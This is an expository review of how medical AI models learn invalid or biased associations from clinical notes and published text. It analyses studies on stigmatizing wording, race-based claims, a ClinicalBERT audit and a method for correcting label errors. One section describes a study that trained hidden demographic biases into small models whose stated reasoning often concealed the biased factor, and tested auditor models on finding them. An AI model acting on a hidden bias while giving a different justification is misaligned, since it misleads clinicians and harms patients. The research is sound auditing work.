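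What a model learns from a word that expresses doubt depends on the outcome it is trained to predict. Suppose only a scan can detect a condition, and physicians who doubt a patient write "claims" in the note and order the scan half as often. Even if the condition is equally common in both groups, a model trained on data that label unscanned patients as healthy will learn that "claims" halves the risk of having it. If the condition is often fatal when untreated, a model trained to predict death could instead learn that "claims" signals a higher risk.

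### Notes with race removed

Deleting information from the notes may not stop a model from using it. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, removed explicit mentions of race from nurses' notes about nearly 58,000 Black and White patients at hospitals in Boston and New York. They then trained models to predict each patient's race from what remained. The best models reached an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. After they also deleted the 25 most revealing words for each race from the Boston notes, the AUC was still 0.73.

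Some of the clues to a patient's race were medical, such as sickle cell disease, which is more common among Black patients. Others reflected how nurses wrote. Among married women in Boston, 64% of White patients had notes that mentioned a husband, compared with 50% of Black patients. The phrase "very difficult" appeared somewhat more often in notes about Black patients. Words for pale, reddened or bruised skin predicted that a patient was White, which may mean that nurses overlooked these signs on darker skin. If so, valid signs are missing from the notes, and changing the labels would not restore them.

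Adam and colleagues then simulated a biased treatment decision using the real notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White patients. They randomly assigned an imaginary condition to half of the patients and assigned treatment for it more often to the White patients. A model trained on these decisions, without race as an input, recommended treatment less often for Black patients. A treatment gap of 10 percentage points produced a gap of about 3 points in the model's recommendations, and a gap of 30 points produced one of nearly 10. The model reproduced only about a third of the bias because it could infer race only imperfectly. Similarly, deleting a false sign from a model's inputs may achieve little if other words in the notes reveal who had it.

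The researchers also concluded that physicians cannot detect the signs of race that the models detect. They showed ten notes to 42 physicians, who guessed the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and usually said that they were guessing. But the researchers had chosen four notes that the model classified correctly, four that it got wrong and two that it was unsure about, so the model would also have scored about 50% on them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that physicians would do worse than the model on a typical set of notes, but it does show that they found these notes uninformative about race, which makes it harder for them to spot a model that relies on it.

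### Stigmatizing phrases and language models

*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment like that of Goddu and colleagues, with nine language models in place of the trainees. The models, which American and Chinese developers released between April 2025 and March 2026, included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1.

Clinical experts wrote four neutral notes, each about an invented patient with a different condition: sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) or fibromyalgia (widespread pain with no confirming test). They prepared 21 stigmatizing replacements for words, phrases or sentences in each note. Seven expressed doubt, seven blamed the patient and seven maligned the patient's character. For example, they replaced "limited by discomfort" with "poor effort" in the description of a knee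 examination. Vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same.

The researchers tested the neutral note, five versions with 1 to 21 replacements of mixed types, and nine versions with 1, 4 or 7 replacements of a single type. They made 128 variants of each version by changing details such as the patient's name, age, gender and race. This gave 1,920 queries for each combination of model and condition, or 69,120 in all. For each query, the model chose one of four treatments that the researchers had scored in advance.

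| Condition | 0 points | 50 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell disease | A non-opioid painkiller | Morphine, or a low dose of the stronger opioid hydromorphone | A high dose of hydromorphone |
| Obesity with knee pain | Continue the current plan | An MRI scan, or referral to a surgeon | Both |
| Cirrhosis | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also admit the patient to remove excess fluid, or refer for transplant evaluation | Both |
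| Fibromyalgia | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also offer the drug pregabalin, or complete forms for adjustments at work | Both |

The models also answered a ten-item questionnaire, designed for clinicians, about their attitude toward the patient. Its items include how much the respondent likes and respects the patient and how likely the patient is to exaggerate discomfort or ignore medical advice.

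All nine models tended to choose less treatment when the notes contained stigmatizing language, though some models' decisions hardly changed for some conditions. Attitude scores fell for every model and every condition. A single stigmatizing sentence lowered both treatment and attitude scores by a statistically significant amount, and the scores fell further as the number of such sentences rose to seven.

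Doubting phrases reduced treatment the most, while blaming phrases worsened attitudes the most. The effect on treatment was largest for fibromyalgia. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because no test result can contradict a doubting phrase, which fits the earlier finding that illusory correlations are strongest where there is no independent check. The effect on treatment was smallest for sickle cell disease, but the effect on attitudes was largest. Among the models, Qwen and DeepSeek changed their treatment choices the most and GLM the least.

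Stigmatizing language had a much larger effect than the patient's stated race, gender, age or name. Huang and colleagues conclude that the main source of unequal treatment by AI is shifting from explicit demographic prejudice to bias in how clinicians write. But they compared up to 21 rewritten passages with a change of a few words, so a larger effect is not surprising. Whether stigmatizing language leads to unequal treatment between groups also depends on how often it appears in each group's notes. Under the narrow definition that Beach and colleagues used, its frequency differed between Black and White patients by about two notes in 1,000, so even a strong response to those terms would have little effect on the average. It could still seriously affect the patients concerned, and broader definitions would give a larger difference.

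### Longer reasoning and self-rewriting

In the main experiment, the models answered with step-by-step reasoning off or set to the minimum. For each condition, the researchers then tried two remedies on the model that had shown the largest effect: DeepSeek for sickle cell disease, Qwen for obesity, Gemini for cirrhosis and LLaMA for fibromyalgia.

The first remedy was to turn the model's reasoning up to a high or maximum setting. This made its treatment decisions less sensitive to the wording but did not remove the effect, and it helped less as the number of stigmatizing phrases grew. For cirrhosis, the benefit almost disappeared in notes with the most phrases. The second remedy, having the model rewrite the note in neutral language and then choose a treatment from its own version, worked less well than reasoning. Neither remedy improved the attitude scores much.

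Huang and colleagues infer that the models cannot recognize stigmatizing language well enough to remove it, although it influences them. Another explanation is that the rewritten notes may still have lacked information that the stigmatizing versions left out. In the neutral sickle cell note, the patient missed an appointment because he has to push his wheelchair three blocks uphill from the bus stop, but the stigmatizing version records only that he "no-showed". The rewriting instructions forbade the model to add anything, so even a perfect rewrite would have left the absence unexplained.

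The tests of both remedies also covered only the worst model for each condition. They show that reasoning does not fully fix the problem, but they don't measure how much of it would remain in a typical model that reasons at length before answering. Software that flags biased wording for a person to review is a separate approach.

### What the models may have been reacting to

The experiment gives good evidence that the wording caused the change, because the researchers controlled everything else in the notes. It is less clear that the change was an error. The researchers gave more treatment a higher score, but the patients were invented, so there are no outcomes to show which treatment was best. A smaller dose of an opioid might sometimes be safer. Even so, a model should respond the same way to two notes that describe the same patient with the same facts, whichever treatment is right.

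The facts differed slightly between the two versions, however. The neutral sickle cell patient "sometimes" needs more oxycodone than prescribed, whereas the stigmatized one "frequently" overuses it. The neutral cirrhosis patient "has remained abstinent from alcohol" for 18 months, while the other "claims to have" done so. A careful reader would be less sure that the second patient had stopped drinking, which matters to a decision about a liver transplant. Like a test order, the word "claims" is evidence of what someone who met the patient believed. Reacting to it is reasonable only if such doubts are related to the truth, and none of these studies compared clinicians' doubts with what turned out to be true.

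The attitude scores have a similar weakness. Several items ask for predictions, such as whether the patient is likely to ignore medical advice or abuse drugs. If a note describes the patient as "noncompliant" and "narcotic dependent", interpreting it correctly would be enough to lower the model's scores. Huang and colleagues take the lower scores as evidence that the model's internal representation of the patient has deteriorated, but they examined only its answers.

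The results may also depend on the particular notes. Each condition had one underlying case, so the 128 variants are closer to repeated measurements of one patient than to 128 patients. We cannot infer from a statistically significant result for that case how often a stray phrase would change a decision in a real record, which may run to hundreds of pages. The sickle cell note was also adapted from the one that Goddu and colleagues had published. The models could have seen it in training along with an explanation of its purpose, which might help explain why their treatment of that patient changed the least.

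Huang and colleagues write that the models "inherit and exacerbate" human biases. No clinicians took the same test, so the experiment can't show that the models react more strongly than people do. It also doesn't show where the reaction came from. "Claims" and "insists" suggest doubt in newspapers and novels as well as in medical records, so a model could have learned to respond to them without reading any clinical notes. It may also have associations about these conditions before it reads any note, or have learned during later training to agree with whoever is writing to it.

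Researchers could test whether models learn this reaction from medical records by training two copies of the same model, one on the original notes and the other on the same notes reworded neutrally. If only the first copy became more sensitive to phrases expressing doubt in new notes, the wording of its training records would be the likely cause.

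## Invalid medical associations in language models

A language model can learn a false medical association from at least three kinds of training material. Clinical notes contain what clinicians concluded about their own patients. Published text, such as textbooks, journal articles and websites, repeats many old claims but also includes the research that refuted them. Developers also train models on human preferences, adjusting them toward the answers people prefer in comparisons. This can teach a model to correct a false claim or merely to avoid stating it.

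Most of the evidence concerns general models, which were trained on far more published text than clinical notes. If such a model repeats a false claim, it may have learned it from the same books clinicians did rather than from medical records. Researchers can directly test whether models learn false claims from records only by using models trained on clinical notes, and they have studied far fewer of these.

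### AI that interprets drawings

The closest parallel to the Chapmans' experiments comes from software that interprets psychological drawings. In the House-Tree-Person test, which John Buck introduced in 1948, a person draws a house, a tree and a human figure, and a psychologist looks for signs of the person's emotions and character. According to *Reasoning Like Experts* (2025), which describes an AI system for this test, an isolated house may suggest detachment, and a tree with exaggerated branches and a weak trunk may suggest emotional instability. As with large eyes and suspiciousness, only a metaphor connects these signs with their meanings.

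*PsyDraw* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar system on drawings by 290 pupils at a Chinese primary school for children whose parents had moved away for work. The system used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with instructions based on professional manuals, to write a report on each child. It flagged 90 children as needing professional attention. The school's psychology teachers then rated how well the reports on their own students matched what they had observed. They rated 206 reports as highly consistent and 7 as having low consistency.

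The teachers had read each report before they judged it, and the reports contained statements that could apply to almost anyone. A sample report on a disturbing drawing described both confidence in making decisions and inner turmoil. Another, on a cheerful drawing, described emotional stability but included advice to look for ways to reduce loneliness. Teachers might have rated a report on a different child's drawing nearly as highly, but the researchers did not test this.

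Wen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Perception to Deep Empathy*, used an automatic method to measure how well a model's interpretations of drawings agreed with experts'. They collected 307 drawings that experts had already interpreted and had the model, Qwen-VL-Plus, interpret them too. A second model converted each interpretation into a list of 2,048 numbers representing its meaning. The researchers then measured how closely the two lists for each drawing pointed in the same direction, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no similarity. The overall average was about 0.75, and the averages for individual experts ranged from 0.60 to 0.77.

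The study has no baseline, so it is hard to tell whether 0.75 is high. Any two interpretations of such drawings will discuss houses, trees, family and self-esteem, so they will resemble each other even if they concern different people. If the model's reading of one drawing and an expert's reading of another typically scored 0.70, a score of 0.75 would mean the model had captured little that was specific to the drawing.

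Even a high score against a proper baseline would not show that the interpretations were valid, because the Chapmans' untrained students, who named largely the same false signs as the clinicians, would also have scored well. Neither study collected information about the person from a source the drawing could not have influenced, such as an interviewer who had not seen it.

Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis that found 39 drawing features associated with mental disorders. Features of the whole drawing predicted the disorders best, which fits the earlier evidence that a general impression of a drawing may carry some information. But the meta-analysis gives little support to the detailed readings that their full system produces. For example, the system inferred from the round, fingerless hands in a doctoral student's drawing that she had trouble turning knowledge into action. Experts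 also disagree about some signs. Wen and colleagues note that a chimney is interpreted as family conflict in some studies and as warmth in others.

The associations in these systems probably came from books. PsyDraw's instructions included the manuals' interpretations, as did those for Wen and colleagues' full system. In the comparison with experts, however, the prompt only asked for a psychological interpretation, so Qwen-VL-Plus had to rely on its training. Its training data may have included books by the same experts, since at least two of them had published on the subject.

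The training data may also have included reviews that reject the signs. If asked about fingerless hands, a model could therefore explain that they reveal nothing about a person's character, but still interpret them when given a drawing. Neither study tested whether its models would call the signs valid.

### Debunked claims about race

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked models directly about false medical claims. They wrote nine questions, some based on the false beliefs that Hoffman and colleagues had found among medical trainees, and put each question five times to ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude between May and August 2023. Two physicians checked every answer for debunked claims about race.

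All four models gave false information about differences in skin thickness between Black and white people, but all correctly denied that white people have larger brains. GPT-4 correctly said every time that pain threshold does not differ by race, while some of Claude's answers gave a biological explanation for a difference. The models gave race-based answers about lung capacity only when the question mentioned a Black patient. Some answers about kidney function adjusted for race even when the question did not mention it.

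Omiye and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have corrected the models' answers on subjects where online misinformation is well known, such as race and genetics. This would explain why the models did better on brain size than on skin thickness, since the people comparing answers would be more likely to recognize a false claim about brain size. Outsiders could not check this because the developers had not published the details of the training.

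The kidney adjustment is a less clear example of an invalid association than skin thickness because it was based on data. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product. A widely used equation from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. Its developers calculated this number from studies that measured kidney function directly. Kidney specialists dropped the adjustment in 2021 because they considered race a social category, not a biological one. The adjustment could also delay care. Doctors usually diagnose chronic kidney disease when the estimate is below 60, and the adjustment raises an estimate of 54 to about 63.

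*A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* (2024) later put the same nine questions to Google's medical models, Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2. Med-PaLM 2 made no inappropriate claims about the genetics of race, brain size or lung capacity, but on closer reading, the two models' answers still had some of the faults that Omiye and colleagues had reported.

Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, repeated the experiment by Hoffman and colleagues with GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, giving the models the ages, sexes and training years of the original trainees. Gemini Pro accepted 24% of the false statements on average, compared with 9% for GPT-4 and 12% for the trainees. Pain ratings did not differ by race overall, but raters who accepted more false statements were less likely to give the Black patient a high pain rating. This result combines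 the models with the trainees, and the separate estimates for GPT-4 are too imprecise to show whether it would have produced the pattern alone.

More recent models seem to treat pain equally across race and sex. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They changed only the patient's race and sex, either stated or suggested by a name. In their main study, none of 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Average pain ratings across patient groups were equivalent to within one point on a 0-to-10 scale. The results for opioids were less precise, and a smaller study of four models could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

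The choice of model made far more difference than the patient's identity. Depending on the model and its settings, the White man received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. Young and Matthews did not ask the models about skin thickness or other false claims, so some of the models may still repeat these claims even if the claims don't affect their pain ratings.

### Claims that a model rejects but still uses

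A model could also reject a false claim when questioned but still rely on it when assessing a patient, which would be harder to detect. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, looked for this in estimates of kidney function. They invented 20,000 patients and gave each one's age, sex, race and creatinine level to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. To find how much weight each model gave to race, they fitted the standard kidney equation to the models' estimates, much as Goldberg had fitted formulas to psychologists' ratings.

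| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for Black patients |
|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 1.159 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |

GPT-4's answers were so close to the abandoned equation's results that it had probably learned the adjustment from published text. Claude exaggerated the adjustment, and Gemini hardly used it. All three models are now old, and mentioning race in the prompt may have led them to treat it as relevant. Han and colleagues did not ask the models whether the adjustment was valid, so we can't tell whether any of them would have rejected it.

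They also examined how the models estimated the risk of heart disease. Gemini treated high uric acid as lowering the risk, although research associates it with higher risk. Yet a formula fitted to Gemini's estimates ranked 357,113 participants in UK Biobank by risk slightly better than a standard American calculator did. As in Dawes's experiments with random weights, a wrong weight can reduce accuracy only slightly, so an accuracy score would not have revealed the uric acid mistake.

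Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to compare models' associations with their decisions more directly in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*. They tested ten models, including GPT-4o, on stereotypes about race, sex, income and other subjects. In one task, models assigned words such as "reliable" and "non-compliant" to one of two groups of patients. A score of 1 meant that every favorable word went to the group that the stereotype favors and every unfavorable word to the other, and 0 meant no overall tendency. GPT-4o scored 0.997 when the two groups were White and Black patients. In the other task, models wrote short profiles of two people and decided, for example, which patient was more likely to follow medical advice. About 66% of these decisions followed the stereotype.

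Jia and colleagues conclude that safety training hides biases without removing them. Their example is a model that refuses to state a stereotype but still applies it. However, they do not report how often the models refused. The word task also required an answer, so a model could not indicate that "non-compliant" fits neither group. Jia and colleagues write that stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices, but their odds ratios were all below 1, so stronger associations went with fewer such choices. They suggest, but did not test, that obvious bias triggers a safety filter while subtle bias escapes it.

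A model can show an association in one task and not in another. GPT-4o's answers matched the stereotype completely when it sorted words about patients with different health insurance, but its choices between such patients went slightly against the stereotype.

### Guesses about sex and drug use

*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2024 and early 2025 on 50 clinician-written cases in which the patient's sex should not have affected the initial diagnosis. When the models had to guess the patient's sex, GPT-4o mini chose female 70% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 36%. All four always guessed male in cardiology and urology, and female in psychiatry. When they could abstain, GPT-4o mini always did, and the other three abstained in 58% to 84% of cases at the middle setting for randomness.

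GPT-4o mini therefore did not guess when it was allowed to abstain, but it still favored one sex when it had to choose. However, the 50 cases covered 44 specialties, so "always" often means ten answers about a single case. A forced choice can also make a weak tendency look absolute. If a model gives "male" a probability of 55% and usually picks the more likely word, nearly all of its answers will be "male".

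The researchers then asked each model for the five most likely diagnoses for a male and a female version of each case. At the middle setting, the two lists differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model, but the typical difference was about one diagnosis. The overlap between the lists, measured as the number of shared diagnoses divided by the number of distinct diagnoses across both lists, averaged 0.66 to 0.78. Lists that differ in one of five diagnoses score 4/6, or 0.67.

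Tsintsiper and colleagues do not report how often two lists for the same sex differed. A model can give different answers to the same question. Young and Matthews cite a study in which one clinical AI system chose a different action in 8.7% of pairs of identical prompts, and in 17.9% of pairs about caution with controlled drugs. The overlap between GPT-4o mini's lists for the two sexes fell from 0.76 at the least random setting to 0.50 at the most random, so chance must have caused some of the differences. Each list combined ten answers, which would have reduced the effect of chance but not removed it.

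*Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (Sakib, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows an association leading models to answers that were clearly wrong, since the notes contained the correct ones. The models read the part of a clinical note that describes a patient's habits and circumstances, and reported whether the patient used drugs or had done so in the past. If the note did not mention drug use, the correct answer was "none". The table shows how often the models wrongly reported drug use.

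| Model | Patient drinks or used to | No drinking recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, no examples | 66% | 29% |
| Llama 70B, three examples | 48% | 12% |
| Llama 70B, step-by-step reasoning | 34% | 7% |
| Llama 8B, no extra training | 73% | 37% |
| Llama 8B, trained on annotated notes | 32% | 12% |

Smoking had a similar effect. When the researchers deleted the references to alcohol, the larger model's error rate for patients who drank fell from 66% to 55%. That drop accounts for less than a third of the gap between the two groups, so something else in the notes must have contributed. The model also made this mistake more often for men who drank (71%) than for women who drank (54%). The percentages are consistent with a sample of 104 men and 41 women, so few that chance could explain much of the difference between men and women. Another model, Qwen, made the error slightly more often for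 women who drank.

People who drink or smoke are more likely to use drugs, so the association is valid. The models' error was to report an inference about the patient as something recorded in the note. If software like this fills in a patient's record, the inference becomes an entry that looks like a clinician's finding, and a later model may be trained on it.

Sakib and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to the models' general training. Further training on clinical notes reduced the errors by more than half. Notes may be a source of false associations, but the people who annotated these notes recorded only what each one said about drugs, so the labels did not depend on what a clinician believed about people who drink.

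### An audit of ClinicalBERT

ClinicalBERT is a 2019 language model that learned to fill in hidden words in clinical notes from MIMIC-III, a database of more than 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital. In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) tested whether the model's associations match the wording of those notes.

The audit used 98 sentences from the notes, such as one about a patient who "requested not to unwrap". In each sentence, Soetan inserted a description such as "black female" before "patient" and hid the key word. Soetan then compared the probability the model gave that word with the probability it gave when the description was "white male". Soetan also counted how often each word appeared in notes about patients of each race.

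Of the 32 associations reported as significant in the audit, 21 ran in the opposite direction to the word counts. This was true of 12 of 15 associations for Black patients, 6 of 8 for Hispanic patients and 3 of 9 for Asian patients. For example, "refused" was about twice as common in notes about Black patients as in notes about White patients, but the model assigned it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a White man. Soetan concludes that the model generates most of its bias rather than inheriting it from the notes.

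If a model did not reproduce even simple patterns of wording in its training notes, that would be evidence against the third premise, that training preserves false associations. Such a model might not reproduce clinicians' false beliefs about signs either, and developers could not remove its biases just by correcting the notes.

The figure of 21 out of 32 is unreliable, however. The audit lists only 17 significant results, and its breakdown of the 32 includes words, such as "cooperative", that are not among those 17, so the total apparently includes results that were not significant. But the disagreement with the notes looks stronger when only the listed results are counted. Of the 16 that can be compared with the word counts, 13 run in the opposite direction.

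A bigger problem is that many of the differences in the notes are tiny. For each race, the published word rates are all multiples of one number, so readers can calculate how many times each word occurred. The rates for Black patients fit a sample of 13,000 words.

| Word | Times in Black patients' notes | Expected at White patients' rate | Model's probability for Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
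| Refused | 20 | 10 | Lower for women |
| Requested | 11 | 6 | Lower for both sexes |
| Declined | 11 | 8 | Lower for both sexes |
| Agreed | 7 | 7 | Lower for both sexes |
| Agitated | 6 | 6 | Lower for both sexes |
| Presented | 66 | 54 | Higher for women |

"Agreed" and "agitated" were about as common in notes about Black patients as in notes about White patients, but they account for four of the 13 contradictions. The samples for the other groups were even smaller, at about 2,400 words for Hispanic patients and 2,100 for Asian patients. "Agitated" occurred once in the Hispanic sample and never in the Asian one, so one or two more occurrences could have reversed the result. The whole database contains far more text, so these counts probably come from a small part of the model's training text.

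The audit also contradicts itself about "compliance", which is more common in White patients' notes according to one passage and in Black patients' notes according to a table. Some of the model's results depend on very few sentences, apparently five for "confused". Soetan reports that all 17 results remained significant after a correction for multiple testing, but two are so close to the cutoff that they could have remained significant only if the correction left out every non-significant test.

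Overall word frequencies would be the wrong comparison for ClinicalBERT's predictions even if they were counted accurately. ClinicalBERT predicts a missing word from the rest of the sentence, so it can learn how often "refused" fills a particular gap, which may differ from how often the word occurs overall. Suppose notes about White patients describe 10 offers of treatment for every 10,000 words, and the patient "refused" 5 and "declined" 5. Notes about Black patients describe 20 offers in the same number of words, of which the patient "refused" 8 and "declined" 12. "Refused" is then more common in notes about Black patients (8 occurrences against 5) but less likely to be the missing word in a sentence about an offer (40% against 50%). Judged by overall frequency, a model that had learned these notes perfectly would appear to contradict them. Soetan acknowledges that the audit used overall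 word frequencies and recommends taking context into account.

The text used to train ClinicalBERT may not have identified which patients were Black. Soetan took each patient's race from the hospital's admission data, but the model learned only from the notes, one short passage at a time. If a note mentions race only at the beginning and says three pages later that the patient refused a drug, the model could not have learned to associate the two from that note, because no passage contains both. Soetan also points out that phrases such as "black female patient" may be rare in the notes, which makes the model's response to them harder to interpret.

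The version of ClinicalBERT in the audit could have picked up bias from text other than the notes, because its developers first trained it on books, Wikipedia and biomedical papers. Running the same test on the model before and after its training on notes would show what the notes added.

Tests of single words may also be a poor guide to how a model performs in practice. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (2025), a systematic review, describes an earlier study that found little bias within ClinicalBERT itself but unequal results between groups when the researchers applied the model to real patient data.

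### Inheritance and amplification

Soetan calls the reversed associations amplification, but the term usually means that a model exaggerates a pattern in its training data without changing its direction. The patient cases that language models write are clearer evidence of amplification in this usual sense. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 described a Black patient in 97% of the sarcoidosis cases it wrote. Sarcoidosis is an inflammatory disease that is more common among Black Americans but not limited to them.

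*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the earlier study of GPT-4 with two models that reason before they answer, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The models wrote 36,000 cases covering 18 conditions, and the researchers compared the invented patients with published US statistics. For the median condition, the share of Black patients was 44 percentage points too high with o3-mini and 31 with DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 with GPT-4. Both models also exaggerated sex differences, usually by assigning too many cases to the sex that has the disease more often.

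A model can produce this exaggeration even if its training data contain no false beliefs. If 60% of published cases of a disease describe women and a model always writes the most typical case, all the patients it describes will be women. Always choosing the most popular move helped the chess models, but the same approach can make a modest tendency universal in a model's output. In a sample of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the model justified its choices by noting that a disease was more prevalent in some group, without giving any figures.

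A model that always makes the patient Black when it writes a typical case of sarcoidosis might still recognize the disease in a White patient when making a diagnosis. But Chapman's definition of illusory correlation includes exaggerated correlations. Medical students who learned from thousands of these cases would come to believe that race and disease are more strongly linked than they are among real patients.

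Researchers need to know a model's training data to trace an association to its source, but companies rarely disclose it. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) instead measures how often diseases appear with words for race and gender in public datasets that developers often use, and compares the results with GPT-4's answers and with actual rates of disease. This comparison can show that a model's associations resemble those in widely used text, but not that the model learned them from that text.

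Training new models on known text gives stronger evidence. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compares models trained on a collection of healthcare text containing 89 billion tokens (words or parts of words) with models trained on general web pages. The healthcare models recommended opioids too readily for some groups, including patients described as American Indian or Middle Eastern, and not readily enough for elderly patients. The models trained on web pages had different biases, as we would expect if models inherit associations from their training text. But the biases also varied with the design of the model, often unpredictably, so it would be hard to predict from the text alone which associations a model will learn. The experiment measured differences between groups of patients and did not include a diagnostic sign known to be worthless.

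## Detecting and correcting copied diagnostic errors

Accuracy scores usually don't reveal copied errors. When an error has been copied, a sign predicts the diagnoses clinicians make but not the conditions patients actually have. Developers can look for this pattern in four steps, though the later steps need data that few hospitals routinely collect.

### A four-step test

The developer begins by finding the signs that affect the model's predictions. If the model is a weighted sum, the weights show this directly. With a more complex model, the developer can take real records, add or remove one sign, and see how much the prediction changes. This test can miss the effect of a sign in clinical notes, because other words in the notes may still reveal it. It therefore also helps to compare the model's predictions for real patients with and without the sign.

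The next step is to check whether patients with the sign receive the charted diagnosis more often than other patients. The third step is to repeat the comparison with an outcome that neither the sign nor the diagnosis could have influenced, such as a definitive test that everyone received or the judgment of an assessor who knew about neither. In both steps, the developer should compare patients who are alike in the other facts the model uses. Otherwise, a worthless sign may look useful because it often accompanies a valid one.

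Few hospitals have such an outcome for every patient, so the fourth step is to repeat the comparison among patients who were tested for a reason unrelated to the sign, such as routine screening before surgery or arrival during a shift when clinicians order more tests.

| Step | Data needed | Result in the invented hospital of 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Find the signs the model relies on | The model and a set of patient records | The prediction is 30% with the sign and 5% without it |
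| Compare charted diagnoses | The training records | 60 of 200 patients with the sign, 40 of 800 without it |
| Compare independent outcomes | A definitive test or blind assessment of every patient | 20 of 200 with the sign, 80 of 800 without it |
| Repeat among patients tested for unrelated reasons | Test results and the reason for each test | About 10% in both groups |

The sign makes a diagnosis six times as likely but does not change the risk of disease, so the model has copied an error. The third step would have missed this if the hospital had tested only the diagnosed patients and the developer had counted everyone else as healthy.

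A sign that predicts the diagnosis more strongly than it predicts the disease is probably valid but overrated, like chest pain in the study of heart attack tests. If a sign predicts the disease but not the diagnosis, clinicians have missed it, and the model probably has too, so the developer also has to check signs that the model does not use.

Even if the hospital tested all 1,000 patients, the measured difference in disease between the two groups could easily be off by 5 percentage points by chance. That is precise enough to rule out a difference in disease as large as the 25-point difference in diagnoses, but not to prove that the sign is worthless. If a disease affects 10% of patients without a sign and 20% of patients with it, a developer needs to test about 200 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 1% and 2%, the developer needs about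 2,300 in each group.

### Audits of models with an installed bias

Even the first step can fail with a language model, because the model may use a fact without mentioning it. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained known biases into versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to see whether an auditor could find them. When answering multiple-choice medical questions, some versions chose rheumatoid arthritis if the patient was a woman, some chose aggressive treatment if the patient was young, and some chose a low-intensity drug or dose if the patient was Asian. The training examples gave only the answer to select, so the researchers did not teach the models how to justify it.

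The researchers kept the 163 models, out of 603, that showed their bias reliably for the intended group and rarely for others. For the arthritis bias, a model had to choose arthritis in at least 75% of test questions about women and at most 5% of those about men. The biased models trained with the most successful method kept 92% to 98% of the original model's accuracy on general medical questions, so an exam score would hardly have revealed the bias.

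The auditor was another language model, Gemma 4 31B. It received ten of the audited model's answers and could then prompt that model for up to 15 turns, including with cases the auditor wrote. The researchers chose the ten answers so that the biased ones were no more likely to be wrong than the others. A third model graded the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5.

The auditor did best on race and worst on age, which matched how openly the models reasoned about each. When they gave the biased answer, their written reasoning used the patient's race in 79% of cases, gender in 44% and age in only 9%. A developer who read the reasoning of a model with the age bias would therefore usually see a different justification for the aggressive treatment.

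Wang and colleagues also gave the auditor tools for examining the model's internal activity. One tool listed words related to that activity, and another altered the activity to push the model toward honesty. The tools helped in the search for the race bias but tended to hinder the search for the age bias. In one audit, the altered model mentioned lithium, a drug that was not in the case. The auditor then pursued an imaginary link between bipolar disorder and lithium and never tested the effect of the patient's age.

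A more persistent auditor might have done better, since this one used an average of only 3.4 of its 15 turns without the tools. But the experiment does not measure how often the auditor would wrongly report a bias in an unbiased model, because every model it audited had an installed bias.

Such an audit can show that a model relies on a fact about the patient, but not whether it should. The researchers knew that their models' associations were wrong because they had introduced those associations themselves. Rheumatoid arthritis is more common in women, so an auditor who found that a hospital's model favored this diagnosis for women would still need patient outcomes to tell whether it did so too strongly.

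### Better labels and statistical correction

The most direct way to correct a copied error is to train the model on a better label. Researchers did this when they replaced the cost of care with a measure that included health. If too few patients have a better label, a developer can try to correct for the errors in the existing one.

The method that Guerdan and colleagues developed needs the label's false-positive rate a and false-negative rate b. It changes the training loss so that the average loss on the flawed labels equals what it would have been on the true outcomes. For a patient with a positive label, the corrected loss is

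[(1 − a)·L₁ − b·L₀] / (1 − a − b)

where L₁ is the ordinary loss if the patient has the disease and L₀ is the ordinary loss if not. A similar formula applies to negative labels. The method uses separate error rates for treated and untreated patients, because treatment can change what gets recorded. In a reanalysis of the cost label, the researchers found that it wrongly marked 64% of low-need patients as high-need if they were enrolled in the extra support program, compared with 37% of those who were not. The method also gives patients different weights to correct for how clinicians chose whom to treat, which works only if the records include everything that influenced both that choice and the outcome.

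The developer has to get a and b from outside knowledge. The share of positive labels among patients who certainly do not have the disease gives a, and the share of negative labels among patients who certainly have it gives b. If the developer knows the overall rate of disease, one of these two groups is enough.

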